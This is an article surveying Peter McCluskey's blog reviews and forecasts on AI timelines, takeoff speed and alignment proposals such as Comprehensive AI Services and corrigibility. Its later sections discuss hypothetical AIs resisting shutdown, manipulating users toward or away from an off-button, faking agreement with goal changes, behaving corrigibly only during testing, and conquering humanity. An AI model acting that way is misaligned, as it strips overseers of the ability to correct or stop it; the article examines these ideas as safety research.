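# Peter McCluskey's Bayesian Investor Blog: Book Reviews and Forecasts on AI Risk

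## The blog, its author and how he reviews books

The Bayesian Investor Blog is the personal website of Peter McCluskey, a stock market investor who has written there since October 2004. Book reviews are its largest category, and the rest is forecasts and essays on markets, politics, diet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The blog's name refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

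He holds a middle position on AI risk. In January 2025 he put the chance of human extinction this century at 12%, down from 15%. That estimate would seem much too high to people who dismiss the danger and much too low to the best-known pessimists.

His writing on the subject assumes readers know a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is much more capable than any human at almost every such task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far above it, and people disagree about whether it would take days or decades. Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend, so a misaligned AI has other goals.

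The pessimists McCluskey argues with most are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence in the near future, humanity will almost certainly go extinct. Stephen McAleese (2026) also sets out this thesis in *IABIED Book Review*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can give an AI only a rough approximation of the values they want it to have, and that an AI able to outsmart humanity would act on the values it actually got. McCluskey shares much of their worry but is far less certain that they are right.

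### An investor among the rationalists

McCluskey's interest in AI is older than his blog. By his own account, he wrote his master's thesis in 1993 on neural nets, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, and correctly predicted that they would form the foundation of AI. That prediction would have been unfashionable for a long time afterwards. Around 2009, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sometimes could not get the chipmaker Nvidia to answer his emails, as McCluskey recounts in his review of *The Thinking Machine* (2026). McCluskey mentions the thesis because he wants readers to treat his advice on AI as better than random.

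The blog's tagline is "Ramblings of a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator", and the first month of posts fits it. McCluskey's first post, on 14 October 2004, was "Idea Futures markets obsolete?". Idea futures is an older name for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. By the end of the month he had also written about seasteading (founding new communities at sea) and published "Badnarik for President", a post named after the Libertarian Party's candidate.

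His ties to the rationalist movement, a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately and many of whom worry about AI, go back nearly as far. In *New blog* (2006), he said he had also started writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog associated with the economist Robin Hanson. In *I've Moved* (2013), he announced that he had moved to Berkeley, partly to be closer to the Center for Applied Rationality and the people around it. LessWrong, the movement's main forum, includes him in its *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement*, which last had a major update in May 2017. It lists him under research analysis and economics, not "AI Risk", and describes his topics as "economics, book reviews, nutrition, prediction markets, etc." LessWrong also carries some of his reviews in full, including his review of *The Thinking Machine*.

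McCluskey makes forecasts both as an investor and as a commentator on AI. In *Predictions* (2018), he gave his own probabilities for most of a set of five-year predictions by Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, because he wanted more people to make numerical long-term forecasts. He followed it with a post called "5 Year Predictions" in February 2023, as the five years ran out. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, he mentions that he took part in a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He also publishes his misses. He posted "I Lose My COVID Bet" in December 2020 and went back over his own investing advice in February 2025.

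He leaves most of his private life out of the blog. In *Livejournal* (2009) he explained that he would put personal posts on another site and keep this one for his "more impersonal intellectual writings". The blog doesn't include all of his reviews either. In 2006 he referred readers who wanted the complete set to Amazon, since he sometimes didn't bother to blog about the less interesting books.

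The blog shows its current category counts beside every post, including old ones, so readers can see how McCluskey's attention shifts between topics. A post can belong to several categories.

| Category | About June 2025 | May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 281 | 289 | 293 |
| Artificial intelligence | 89 | 109 | 123 |
| Investing | 83 | 88 | 90 |
| Health | 111 | 114 | 114 |
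| Prediction markets ("Idea Futures") | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The blog's AI category gained 34 posts in about eighteen months. Its parent category, Science and Technology, grew by the same number, while the other subcategories, including a large one on the human mind, did not grow. Judging by the titles in the archive, three of McCluskey's 21 posts in 2014 were on AI, compared with at least fourteen of 30 in 2025.

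### The AI books

McCluskey was reviewing books about AI well before the subject attracted a large audience. These are the main books and long essays he reviewed, with the date of each review.

| Review | Work | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | *Beyond AI* | J. Storrs Hall | The state of AI and the ethics of machines |
| February 2014 | *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat | The case that AGI could end humanity, for general readers |
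| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | How superintelligence might arise and why it would be hard to control |
| May 2016 | *The Age of Em* | Robin Hanson | An economy run by software copies of human brains |
| January 2020 | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | A proposal for AI that stays uncertain about what people want |
| November 2020 | *The Precipice* | Toby Ord | Threats to humanity's survival, AI among them |
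| September 2023 | *The Coming Wave* | Mustafa Suleyman | AI and biotechnology, and the difficulty of containing them |
| April 2024 | *Deep Utopia* | Nick Bostrom | What people would live for if technology solved their problems |
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | A long essay forecasting AGI within a few years |
| January 2025 | *Uncontrollable* | Darren McKee | An introduction to the risks of superintelligence |
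| September and October 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | The case that superintelligence would kill everyone |
| January 2026 | *The Thinking Machine* | Stephen Witt | Jensen Huang and Nvidia |
| April 2026 | *The Infinity Machine* | Sebastian Mallaby | Demis Hassabis and the AI company DeepMind |

By early December 2026 he had added posts with the titles of two more books, Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* and Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete*.

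The reviews are short and often blunt. McCluskey (2015) called Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* "strange" but allowed that it had "some entertainment value". In his 2014 review of *Our Final Invention*, he criticized Barrat for lacking curiosity about why so many AI experts disagreed with him, and concluded that Barrat would therefore change few minds among people who already had an opinion. McCluskey thinks the danger is real, but he is at least as hard on weak arguments for that view as on weak arguments against it.

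His middle position already appears in his 2007 review of Hall's *Beyond AI*. Hall had called it "ludicrous" to imagine one AI taking over the world by its own efforts. McCluskey agreed that some people imagined an improbably fast takeoff, but he thought Hall had dismissed the whole family of scenarios without much thought. Hall's hopes rested on AIs having reasons to cooperate with each other and with people. McCluskey answered that if AIs with general-purpose intelligence improved at different rates for long enough, the gap between them could make most of that reasoning irrelevant. He compared this to the Neanderthals, who had little opportunity to adapt while humans accumulated knowledge. He said he didn't know how to analyse whether they would have fared better if they had learned to trade with humans.

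He also criticized one of Hall's reasons for optimism, the observation that career criminals tend to have low intelligence. This is reassuring only if the number of criminals is what matters, because one fairly smart criminal can do enormous harm. McCluskey gave Mao as an example.

Two of the 2026 reviews show more of how he works. Witt claims that Huang never offered a political opinion, but McCluskey searched and found opinions on immigration and export restrictions. McCluskey also values decisions in dollars, as an investor would. Huang made AI Nvidia's top priority in or soon after 2013, despite his software team's negative reaction, and McCluskey estimates that this decision was worth a trillion dollars.

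In the other review, of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), McCluskey retracts his earlier dismissal of Suleyman's warning that job losses from AI would wreck tax revenue. He had dismissed it in his review of *The Coming Wave* (2023). Mallaby's book raised his opinion of Suleyman "significantly", he writes, and after looking at the tax question again he finds the concern reasonable. He expects a few months or years of strain on the scale of COVID-19 before government revenues become ample.

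### One review up close: *Uncontrollable*

McCluskey's review of *Uncontrollable* (2025) is a good example of his reviewing because he likes the book but spends most of the review arguing with it. He calls it "by far the best introduction" to the dangers for newcomers to the subject. The book was fourteen months old by then, and most AI books that old contain something that events have discredited, but he found no clear example in this one. Nearly everything in it was familiar to him, yet it changed his mind a little by sending him back to questions he had neglected for a few years. He says the rest of the review is complaints, mostly about overconfidence. He estimates that together they reduce the book's value by perhaps 10% compared with an ideal one, which he says he is not wise enough to write.

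McCluskey is lenient about McKee's timelines. Near the start of the book, McKee predicts superintelligence in ten years, but later he says maybe ten, maybe thirty. McCluskey thinks this inconsistency reflects expert uncertainty fairly well. He adds that the leading AI companies had since begun to sound confident of reaching superintelligence within five years, and asks whether they know more than other experts or had been "selected for optimism".

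McCluskey disagrees with McKee mainly over Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which McKee uses to show how a superintelligence could go wrong. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless that would break the First. McKee says the laws "are not even remotely viable", and wonders whether an AI bound by them could perform surgery, since a surgeon has to cut the patient. McCluskey thinks current AIs already have enough common sense to handle that case. Five years earlier, he had worried that people would need to program something like the laws into AIs too simple to understand them. By 2025, he estimated, some AIs understood the laws better than 90% of humans do, while their goals were still malleable enough for developers to instil new ones, at least partly.

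This is the most important step in the review, and it has a gap that McCluskey partly concedes. An AI can understand a rule without having the goal of obeying it. He has "a few lingering concerns" about how thoroughly developers can turn a system trained to predict the next word into one whose goal is to obey the laws, and he doubts that AI companies will care enough to resolve conflicts between that goal and everything else they train it to do.

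He fears an AI that takes the First Law seriously, because letting no human come to harm through inaction would mean moving most of the world's resources out of beer, skiing and fancy churches and into curing cancer and depression. He tried the idea on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When he asked in the abstract, Claude's predictions suggested to him that future AIs would treat the First Law much as an ordinary person under the same orders would. He then pressed it about projects such as curing cancer and talked it into predicting that well over 90% of rich countries' GDP would go to reducing harm. This is very weak evidence about future AIs, because he led the model to its answer. He himself calls the test "half-hearted" and wonders if Claude was telling him what he wanted to hear. The thought experiment still leads him to conclude that obedience should rank above preventing harm, the reverse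 of Asimov's order.

McCluskey thinks McKee never quite explains why misalignment would mean extinction, which is the point that matters most to a newcomer. If he had only this book to go on, he would expect a large risk of something milder, a safe and mediocre existence like that of the humans in the film *WALL-E*, and would be puzzled that so many experts talk about everyone dying. He forgives the omission because few decisions in the near future depend on whether AIs would treat people as pets or as humans treated the Neanderthals.

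McCluskey finds McKee more convincing on why people will hand over control to AI. AI will be addictive, like a more extreme social media. Someone who expects to die within a few years may reasonably accept a lot of danger for even a 1% chance of centuries more life. Armed forces that wait for human decisions will be too slow against more automated rivals. McCluskey considers the case "more than sufficient to create a presumption of danger", but not conclusive.

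McKee's chapter on solutions disappoints McCluskey. McKee calls for a moonshot to develop safe, advanced AI within the decade, but McCluskey thinks many of his policies would just make people think 10% more carefully while continuing on a risky path. Required labels on AI-made content would catch amateurs, but a misaligned superintelligence or a professional disinformation agency would ignore them. Stricter liability for AI companies is one of the safer ideas, though if it slowed American firms much, the most powerful AIs might come from countries with weaker legal systems. Public funding for alignment research comes closest to a moonshot, but the comparison with the Apollo programme fails because NASA could hire rocket scientists with proven expertise. Many people in alignment believe they are experts, and there is nothing close to agreement on whose ideas are promising. McCluskey would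 have liked to blame McKee for this, but he admits that the chapter is uncomfortably close to an accurate picture of the leading safety plans.

At the end of the post, McCluskey says that rethinking alignment in light of recent evidence lowered his estimate of human extinction this century from 15% to 12% and raised his estimate of a "safe but disappointing" future to 10%. The post accidentally omits the earlier figure for the second estimate. He shows no calculation for either number and does not divide the extinction risk by cause, so readers cannot check how much the argument about Asimov's laws affected his estimates. But the changes do show that as AIs got better at understanding people, he became somewhat less worried about extinction and more worried about a disappointing future. He warns that nobody, including himself, knows enough to be very confident about any of this.

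McCluskey reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* twice. He wrote the first review, in September 2025, for the general readers of the book site Goodreads, and called Part 1 essential reading for anyone not yet at least mildly worried about AI. Twelve days later came the second, "IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence", which he wrote for LessWrong, whose readers already know the debate. It discusses where he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares claim too much.

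## How fast he expects AI to advance

McCluskey expects AI to surpass people in the early 2030s, sooner than most forecasters do. He also expects the last stretch before superintelligence to take years, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares long argued as if it would happen very suddenly. He reached both views using a forecasting method he learned partly from research on political predictions and partly from the stock market.

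### How he forecasts

McCluskey reviewed the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* in 2006 and the statistician Nate Silver's book on prediction, *The Signal and the Noise*, in 2012. Tetlock scored experts' political forecasts against what happened and found that foxes, who combine many smaller ideas, do better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. In *AGI Foom* (2014), McCluskey says investing taught him the same lesson. He had moved away from tempting models that let a single belief or number dominate his conclusion, and now wanted several lines of reasoning behind any decision.

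Forecasters also distinguish the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out, from the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand. In *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey went back to Tetlock and Silver to decide whether a rigorous survey of experts or the outside view guards better against bias. He concluded that this was "the wrong question". Tetlock tells forecasters to balance the two views, and neither he nor Silver suggests that sticking dogmatically to the outside view wins forecasting contests. McCluskey was glad to have both approaches and wanted more.

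McCluskey's default assumption is that "nothing ever happens", meaning that the future will mostly be like the past and many of the claims that excite the news media won't matter. He calls this an important lesson for anyone who wants to become a superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. In his first review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that this default had helped him make money in the stock market, but that the exceptions were still painful. His most obvious example of an exception is COVID-19. He had become complacent because, for a century, pandemics had done less harm to the US than alarmists had led people to expect.

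McCluskey offers no general way to spot exceptions to the default. For AI, he relies on many graphs of progress and his own informal estimate of how wide a range of tasks AI can handle. He admits that if he were new to the subject, he would feel confused about how urgent it is.

### The case against a takeoff in days

In July 2014, McCluskey applied this method to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His review called Bostrom's discussion of takeoff speed "disappointingly philosophical". Bostrom gave a vague probability, which McCluskey found implausibly high, that AI would go from human-equivalent to more powerful than all of humanity within days. Bostrom had barely checked this against evidence on how intelligence evolved or how software improves. McCluskey attributed nearly all of their disagreement about the likelihood of a winner-take-all outcome to takeoff speed, since a slow takeoff gives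 rivals time to keep up with the leader.

He attempted the missing check himself in *AGI Foom*. Foom is a very fast takeoff, in days or weeks, driven by AI improving itself. He asked whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether returns to effort diminish. He used as many comparisons as he could find, some from a survey of software progress by the researcher Katja Grace.

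| Evidence | Pattern | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's model of growth over two million years | Mostly steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate | Weak support for a slow to moderate takeoff |
| The Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores | Steady improvement | Many small insights |
| Data compression on a standard set of files | 20% improvement in the first seven years, under 2% in the last four | Strongly diminishing returns |
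| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | Solving time fell 19% a year between 2007 and 2011 | A moderate number of medium-sized insights |
| Computer chess | Software gains similar to hardware gains, in erratic steps | Fewer and bigger insights, none of them big compared with 50 years of progress |

McCluskey gave the most weight to data compression. Several people who study intelligence consider it a good model of intelligence, since a program can only compress data well by finding patterns in it. He forecast a moderate takeoff speed, with a lot of uncertainty, and expected one important jump to faster growth when software reached human level.

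Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of argument and complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side proposes its favourite comparison and ignores the other's. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wanted forecasters to work from the mechanisms behind growing intelligence rather than from analogies to supposedly similar historical events. McCluskey replied that the outside view doesn't require anyone to pick a single reference class. He added that people have already used general abilities to improve general abilities, for instance when scientists used scientific methods to improve scientific methods.

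A better objection to his table is that human programmers made all of those software improvements, while in a takeoff AIs would do much of the work. Past rates could therefore be a poor guide to the speed of a takeoff. McCluskey allows for this with his one-time jump, but he didn't say how big it would be. When Hanson asked about it in the comments, McCluskey replied that he was being vague because he was "rather uncertain".

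### Why he thinks Hanson is too slow

Hanson's forecasts are at the other extreme. *The Age of Em* describes an economy of software brain copies, or ems, which can only last if AI designed in other ways takes a long time to arrive. Hanson had informally asked researchers with twenty years of experience how far their field had moved toward human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5–10% of the way, and saw no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would take at least another century, and perhaps many.

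In *AGI Timelines*, McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right on this timing, even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems. He mainly criticized Hanson for using the median subfield. The median makes sense if AI needs success in many areas, such as vision and language, but less sense if the subfields are rival guesses about how to build intelligence, because a few good guesses can then make the rest obsolete. Neural networks were already making genetic algorithms (programs that imitate natural selection) obsolete.

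McCluskey also thought Hanson had ignored that the smarter ems in his scenario would speed up AI research, perhaps by more than a factor of two. He mostly accepted Hanson's arguments against an intelligence explosion but warned readers not to put strong confidence in them.

Nine years later, McCluskey returned to the dispute in *IABIED* (2025), his second review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks Hanson was probably right that the research he asked about would have needed at least a century to reach human level. But those researchers worked on elegant models of probabilistic reasoning, while people who mostly went to a different conference were noticing that neural networks had begun to improve faster. McCluskey thinks Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Hanson's mistake when they say scientists have made little progress in seventy years on understanding intelligence and how to craft it, because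 they too are judging progress by a research programme that others may bypass.

This diagnosis also weakens his own work from 2014, because most of the programs in his table were not neural networks either. He did mention one large jump in computer vision, but guessed that such jumps account for only a modest fraction of progress.

### The tournament of 2022

McCluskey could debate these questions with other forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could also earn money for persuading others. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants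 would say.

The organisers probably counted McCluskey as a superforecaster. At least two people who quoted his account of the tournament describe him as one, and he says he took part in a later FRI survey "as a superforecaster".

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. In January 2025, McCluskey put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 12%, twice the experts' median and twelve times the superforecasters'.

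Months of argument barely changed either side's views. In *Forecasting existential risks*, the main report on the tournament, Karger and colleagues (2023) call this failure to converge their most puzzling scientific question. McCluskey found it less puzzling. In July 2023 he wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The organisers spread people over 59 questions, while he would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman levels. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was just more hype, and he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he suspected that many of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

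McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from differing views of how powerful AI would become this century. One result partly supports him. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their risk estimates more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%, so they must have had other reasons for optimism.

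Some of the gap may also reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The estimates are also sensitive to how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

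By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, which fits McCluskey's complaint about people who dismissed AI as hype. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, even though the experts were more worried about AI. These results don't show which group's extinction forecasts were more accurate.

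### AI 2027 and the last three years

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents two detailed scenarios in which AI learns to do AI research and soon surpasses humans. The key milestone in its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) is a superhuman coder inside a leading AI company. In the scenarios, the coder arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows about a year later. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for the coder, but the forecasters' medians fell between 2028 and 2033.

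In *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025), McCluskey wrote that the AI 2027 scenarios would prove "moderately wrong, but close enough to be scary". Since mid-2024 he had expected a mildly superhuman coder around 2029. He expected superintelligence about three years after that, which would put it around 2032.

One reason for the longer gap is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose writing code takes half the time in AI research, and AI makes coding 100 times faster. The whole process then takes 50.5% of its former time, so research goes only about twice as fast. After that, the pace depends on how soon AI can also choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. McCluskey also expected AIs to spend a significant period with only a partial understanding of their own thinking, whereas the scenario has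 a sudden breakthrough.

He also disagreed with how the scenarios depict competition, with exactly two AI projects close enough to the lead to matter and all others at least three months behind. He gave that a 20% chance and expected three to six projects to be that close. He was unsure whether a three-month lead would be decisive. Historical analogies such as Cortés and the Aztecs didn't give him much confidence, though they suggested to him that accumulated knowledge matters more than differences in intelligence.

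More projects also mean more chances for a fire alarm, meaning an event or demonstration frightening enough to change how companies or governments treat AI. The scenarios include no alarm scary enough to make people much more cautious, an assumption he gave a 50% chance of being right.

### What takeoff speed changes

McCluskey thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends heavily on a fast takeoff, though they deny this. In *IABIED*, he writes that an AI that gained "god-like powers" within days of reaching human level would almost certainly be able to conquer humanity. If AI instead took a decade to become clearly but not dramatically smarter than any human at every task, conquest would look unlikely.

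The reason is that people could build better defences in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence by comparison with any single human, but they often write as if it meant smarter than humanity collectively. McCluskey expects humanity to be much harder for a superintelligence to defeat than it would have been in 2025, because AIs a little smarter than a single person will have helped build humanity's defences. He thinks it will be a close call whether those defences improve fast enough. The defences also have to be trustworthy, so his argument relies on some success in alignment, about which he is again more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares.

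Takeoff speed also affects whether AIs would keep their promises. An AI with a decisive advantage has little reason to honour a deal with people. In a multipolar world, where many AIs have comparable power, an AI would need trading partners and might care about its reputation. The book convinced McCluskey that he had been overconfident about these deals, and he is now mildly pessimistic. But he has trouble respecting anyone who is more than 80% sure that AIs would break such deals.

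His fire alarm estimates show most clearly how much depends on how fast AI advances. He puts the chance that an alarm will significantly alter AI policy at better than 50%, but would put it at "more like 5%" if he believed in MIRI's version of foom.

These two numbers limit how likely he can think foom is, although he doesn't make this calculation himself. If *f* is his probability of foom and *a* is the probability of a policy-changing alarm if there is no foom, his overall probability of an alarm is 0.05*f* + *a*(1 − *f*), which has to exceed 0.5. If an alarm is certain without foom, *f* must be below about 53%. The limit falls to 40% if an alarm is 80% likely without foom, and to about 18% if it is 60% likely. So unless he thinks an alarm is nearly certain in a slower takeoff, he must think foom is less likely than not.

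His own three-year estimate falls between the two cases he uses to make the point. Three years would give governments time to react, but much less than a decade would. He seems aware of this, since he expects takeoff to be fast enough that Yudkowsky and Soares will look overconfident but not foolish.

### His timelines against the evidence of 2026

The AI 2027 team first moved towards McCluskey's date and then past it. By late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of late 2029 for an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This milestone is close to McCluskey's but not identical. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the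 estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites AI's continuing struggle to run a business as evidence of slower progress, and also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. On balance, though, McCluskey's forecast of 2029 now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

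His boldest forecasts concern the economy and appear in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), which gives the answers he submitted in February 2026 to questions about AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. He gave slow progress a 3% chance, moderate 48% and rapid 49%. Superforecasters as a group gave slow progress 45%, and he gave rapid progress the highest probability of any of them. Economists gave rapid progress an average of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

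He also predicted that the US economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%. The median forecast for 2045 to 2050 was 2.5% among both the superforecasters and the economists. Over twenty years, the economy would grow to about 260 times its original size at 32% a year, compared with about 1.6 times at 2.5%.

McCluskey reasons that a shortage of workers limits growth today, and that human-level AI would act like very rapid population growth. Growth would then be limited by something like how fast factories can build robots. FRI's analysis suggests that forecasters disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it will become. McCluskey thinks this distinction won't hold over ten years or more, because capable AIs could found and run new companies without waiting for old ones to adopt them. He was surprised that even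 the AI experts expected so little growth, and wondered whether only the AI company employees who saw the least impact from AI had been willing to take time for the survey. Only 30 of the 2,209 industry professionals FRI had listed took part.

He has been too optimistic about the spread of AI before. In *Predictions*, he gave a 60% chance that self-driving trucks would replace at least 5% of US truck drivers by 2023, while Scott Alexander gave 10%. Nothing close to that happened. In the same post, he was 80% confident that Nvidia's 2022 revenue would be between $14 billion and $24 billion, but it was higher, at about $27 billion.

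## How hard he thinks it is to make AI safe

McCluskey expects superintelligence within a decade, so his hopes depend heavily on how hard alignment is. He thinks MIRI exaggerates the difficulty, and he calls this his biggest disagreement with them in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a reply to MIRI's introduction to the dangers of AI. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building a superintelligence without a catastrophe is no harder than the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

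About half of McCluskey's optimism comes from two proposals, one to build advanced AI out of many parts with narrow goals and the other to give an AI the single goal of accepting correction. The rest comes from many weaker arguments that he finds harder to put into words, so readers can't check them.

### Many narrow AIs instead of one agent

The first proposal is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), by Eric Drexler, who is best known for his early work on nanotechnology. McCluskey reviewed it in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). Drexler objects to the assumption that advanced AI has to be one general-purpose agent. He doesn't dispute that aligning an AI's values with human values is hard, or that a self-improving AI would be dangerous.

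Drexler's main example is Google's translation software. It could have a very sophisticated model of the world, but its only goal would be to translate the next piece of text. Drexler thinks developers could combine many such components into a system with broad abilities, without giving any of them goals about the distant future. Some components could help design better ones, so AI would still speed up AI research, but no single AI would be improving itself. Drexler had changed his advice on nanotechnology in a similar way. After people began to worry about "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves, he recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself.

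An agent told to cure cancer might choose a solution that most people wouldn't accept, such as copying patients' minds into computers. Under CAIS, people would use AI to help divide the project into smaller tasks, and would reject any task they couldn't evaluate. McCluskey guessed that these checks might delay a cure by hours or months, and thought most people would accept the delay.

He had doubts about CAIS from the start. He found it hard to say whether a program's goal is narrow once the program can remember things. He also thought a unified agent might work better, just as companies run by people like Elon Musk seem more eager to improve than the post office does. However, he distrusted comparisons between AIs and people. The plan also assumes that fairly responsible organisations will build powerful AI well before anyone else can.

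McCluskey also wrote that if developers needed to give AIs broad goals to compete, that would show that the risks were high and that something was wrong with CAIS. By the time of *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (2024), he thought competition was pushing companies to give AIs long-term goals, which comes close to this warning sign. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise writes that every major AI lab explicitly aims to build AIs that form goals and carry out long-term plans.

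In 2025, McCluskey still counted CAIS among his reasons for optimism, but he added that it would need either regulation or a fire alarm, because narrow AI won't automatically develop faster than agents. CAIS may therefore show that a safer path exists, but it gives little reason to expect companies to take it.

### An AI with only one goal

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its human overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making this an AI's only goal, and McCluskey's 2024 post explains the idea for a wider audience. A corrigible AI would do what its user would want if the user were fully informed. It would normally obey commands, keep records of its reasoning, point out problems and shut down when told to. It would also avoid overreaching. If a user would prefer that people in another country didn't die of malaria, the AI shouldn't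 conclude that the user wants it to prevent those deaths.

McCluskey uses a rule against depicting violence to show why adding other goals is dangerous. If an AI company trained its AI to follow this rule, the AI might come to treat it as a permanent goal. The AI would then have a reason to resist changes to its goals, or to fake agreement with them, because a change could lead it to depict violence later. But people may well want to change the rule, for example so that the AI can accurately show a company's cruelty to animals. McCluskey thinks many human values are rules of thumb that suit a particular time and place, so an AI that protected them permanently would almost certainly protect some that had become obsolete.

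If corrigibility is the only goal, early mistakes should be easier to fix. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible AI would help its overseers make it more corrigible, and so would tend to move towards full corrigibility. Researchers call this a basin of attraction. McCluskey expects corrigibility to be fragile at first. An AI would accept correction in situations that resemble its training, but would be less predictable elsewhere.

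He guesses that if AI labs followed this approach with "a rocket-science level of diligence", the chances of success would be no worse than Project Apollo's. He doesn't think the labs are close to that level of caution. He has no concrete method for verifying that an AI is corrigible, or for handling conflicts between users who want different corrections. He sees corrigibility mainly as a way to gain time until smarter minds can evaluate longer-term strategies.

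Harms's work also changed McCluskey's mind about Stuart Russell, who proposed in *Human Compatible* that AIs should stay uncertain about what people want. McCluskey had been rather sceptical five years earlier, but now thinks Russell was mostly on the right track.

### Whether corrigibility is "anti-natural"

Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility is "anti-natural" for an AI that chooses its actions by their consequences, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it or switches the AI off. He compares training such an AI to accept correction with teaching a system arithmetic and then making it say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

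MIRI illustrates the problem with a shutdown button. The AI has one score for doing its task and another for shutting down. It tries to maximise the task score until someone presses the button, and the shutdown score afterwards. If it expects to score 10 on the task and 6 on shutting down, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the scores are the other way round, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its user. A designer could adjust the scores so that the AI expects 10 either way. But if a setback then lowered its expected task score to 7, it would once more have a reason to get the button pressed. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats such failures in toy models as a sign of even messier obstacles in the real world.

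McCluskey replies that corrigibility looks anti-natural only because MIRI has combined it with a conflicting goal, *U*₁. Without that goal, the AI has no separate task to protect.

He pressed this point in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that presents MIRI's reasons for confidence, and asked why Harms's work had received so little reaction. One commenter answered that the hard part is getting such an AI. The commenter argued that an AI with some other goal would also act corrigibly during testing, because that would help it keep its goal, and that current training methods can't distinguish the two.

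Harms, who developed the proposal, partly agreed with McCluskey but was considerably less hopeful about it. He thought a corrigible AI might be possible without a major theoretical breakthrough, and didn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so sure it wasn't. But he thought McCluskey went too far in calling it an engineering problem. His hopes depended on "a big set of ifs" on which he wouldn't bet his career, "much less the world". He didn't know whether the pull towards corrigibility was stronger than the pull away from it, and much preferred that nobody build a superintelligence.

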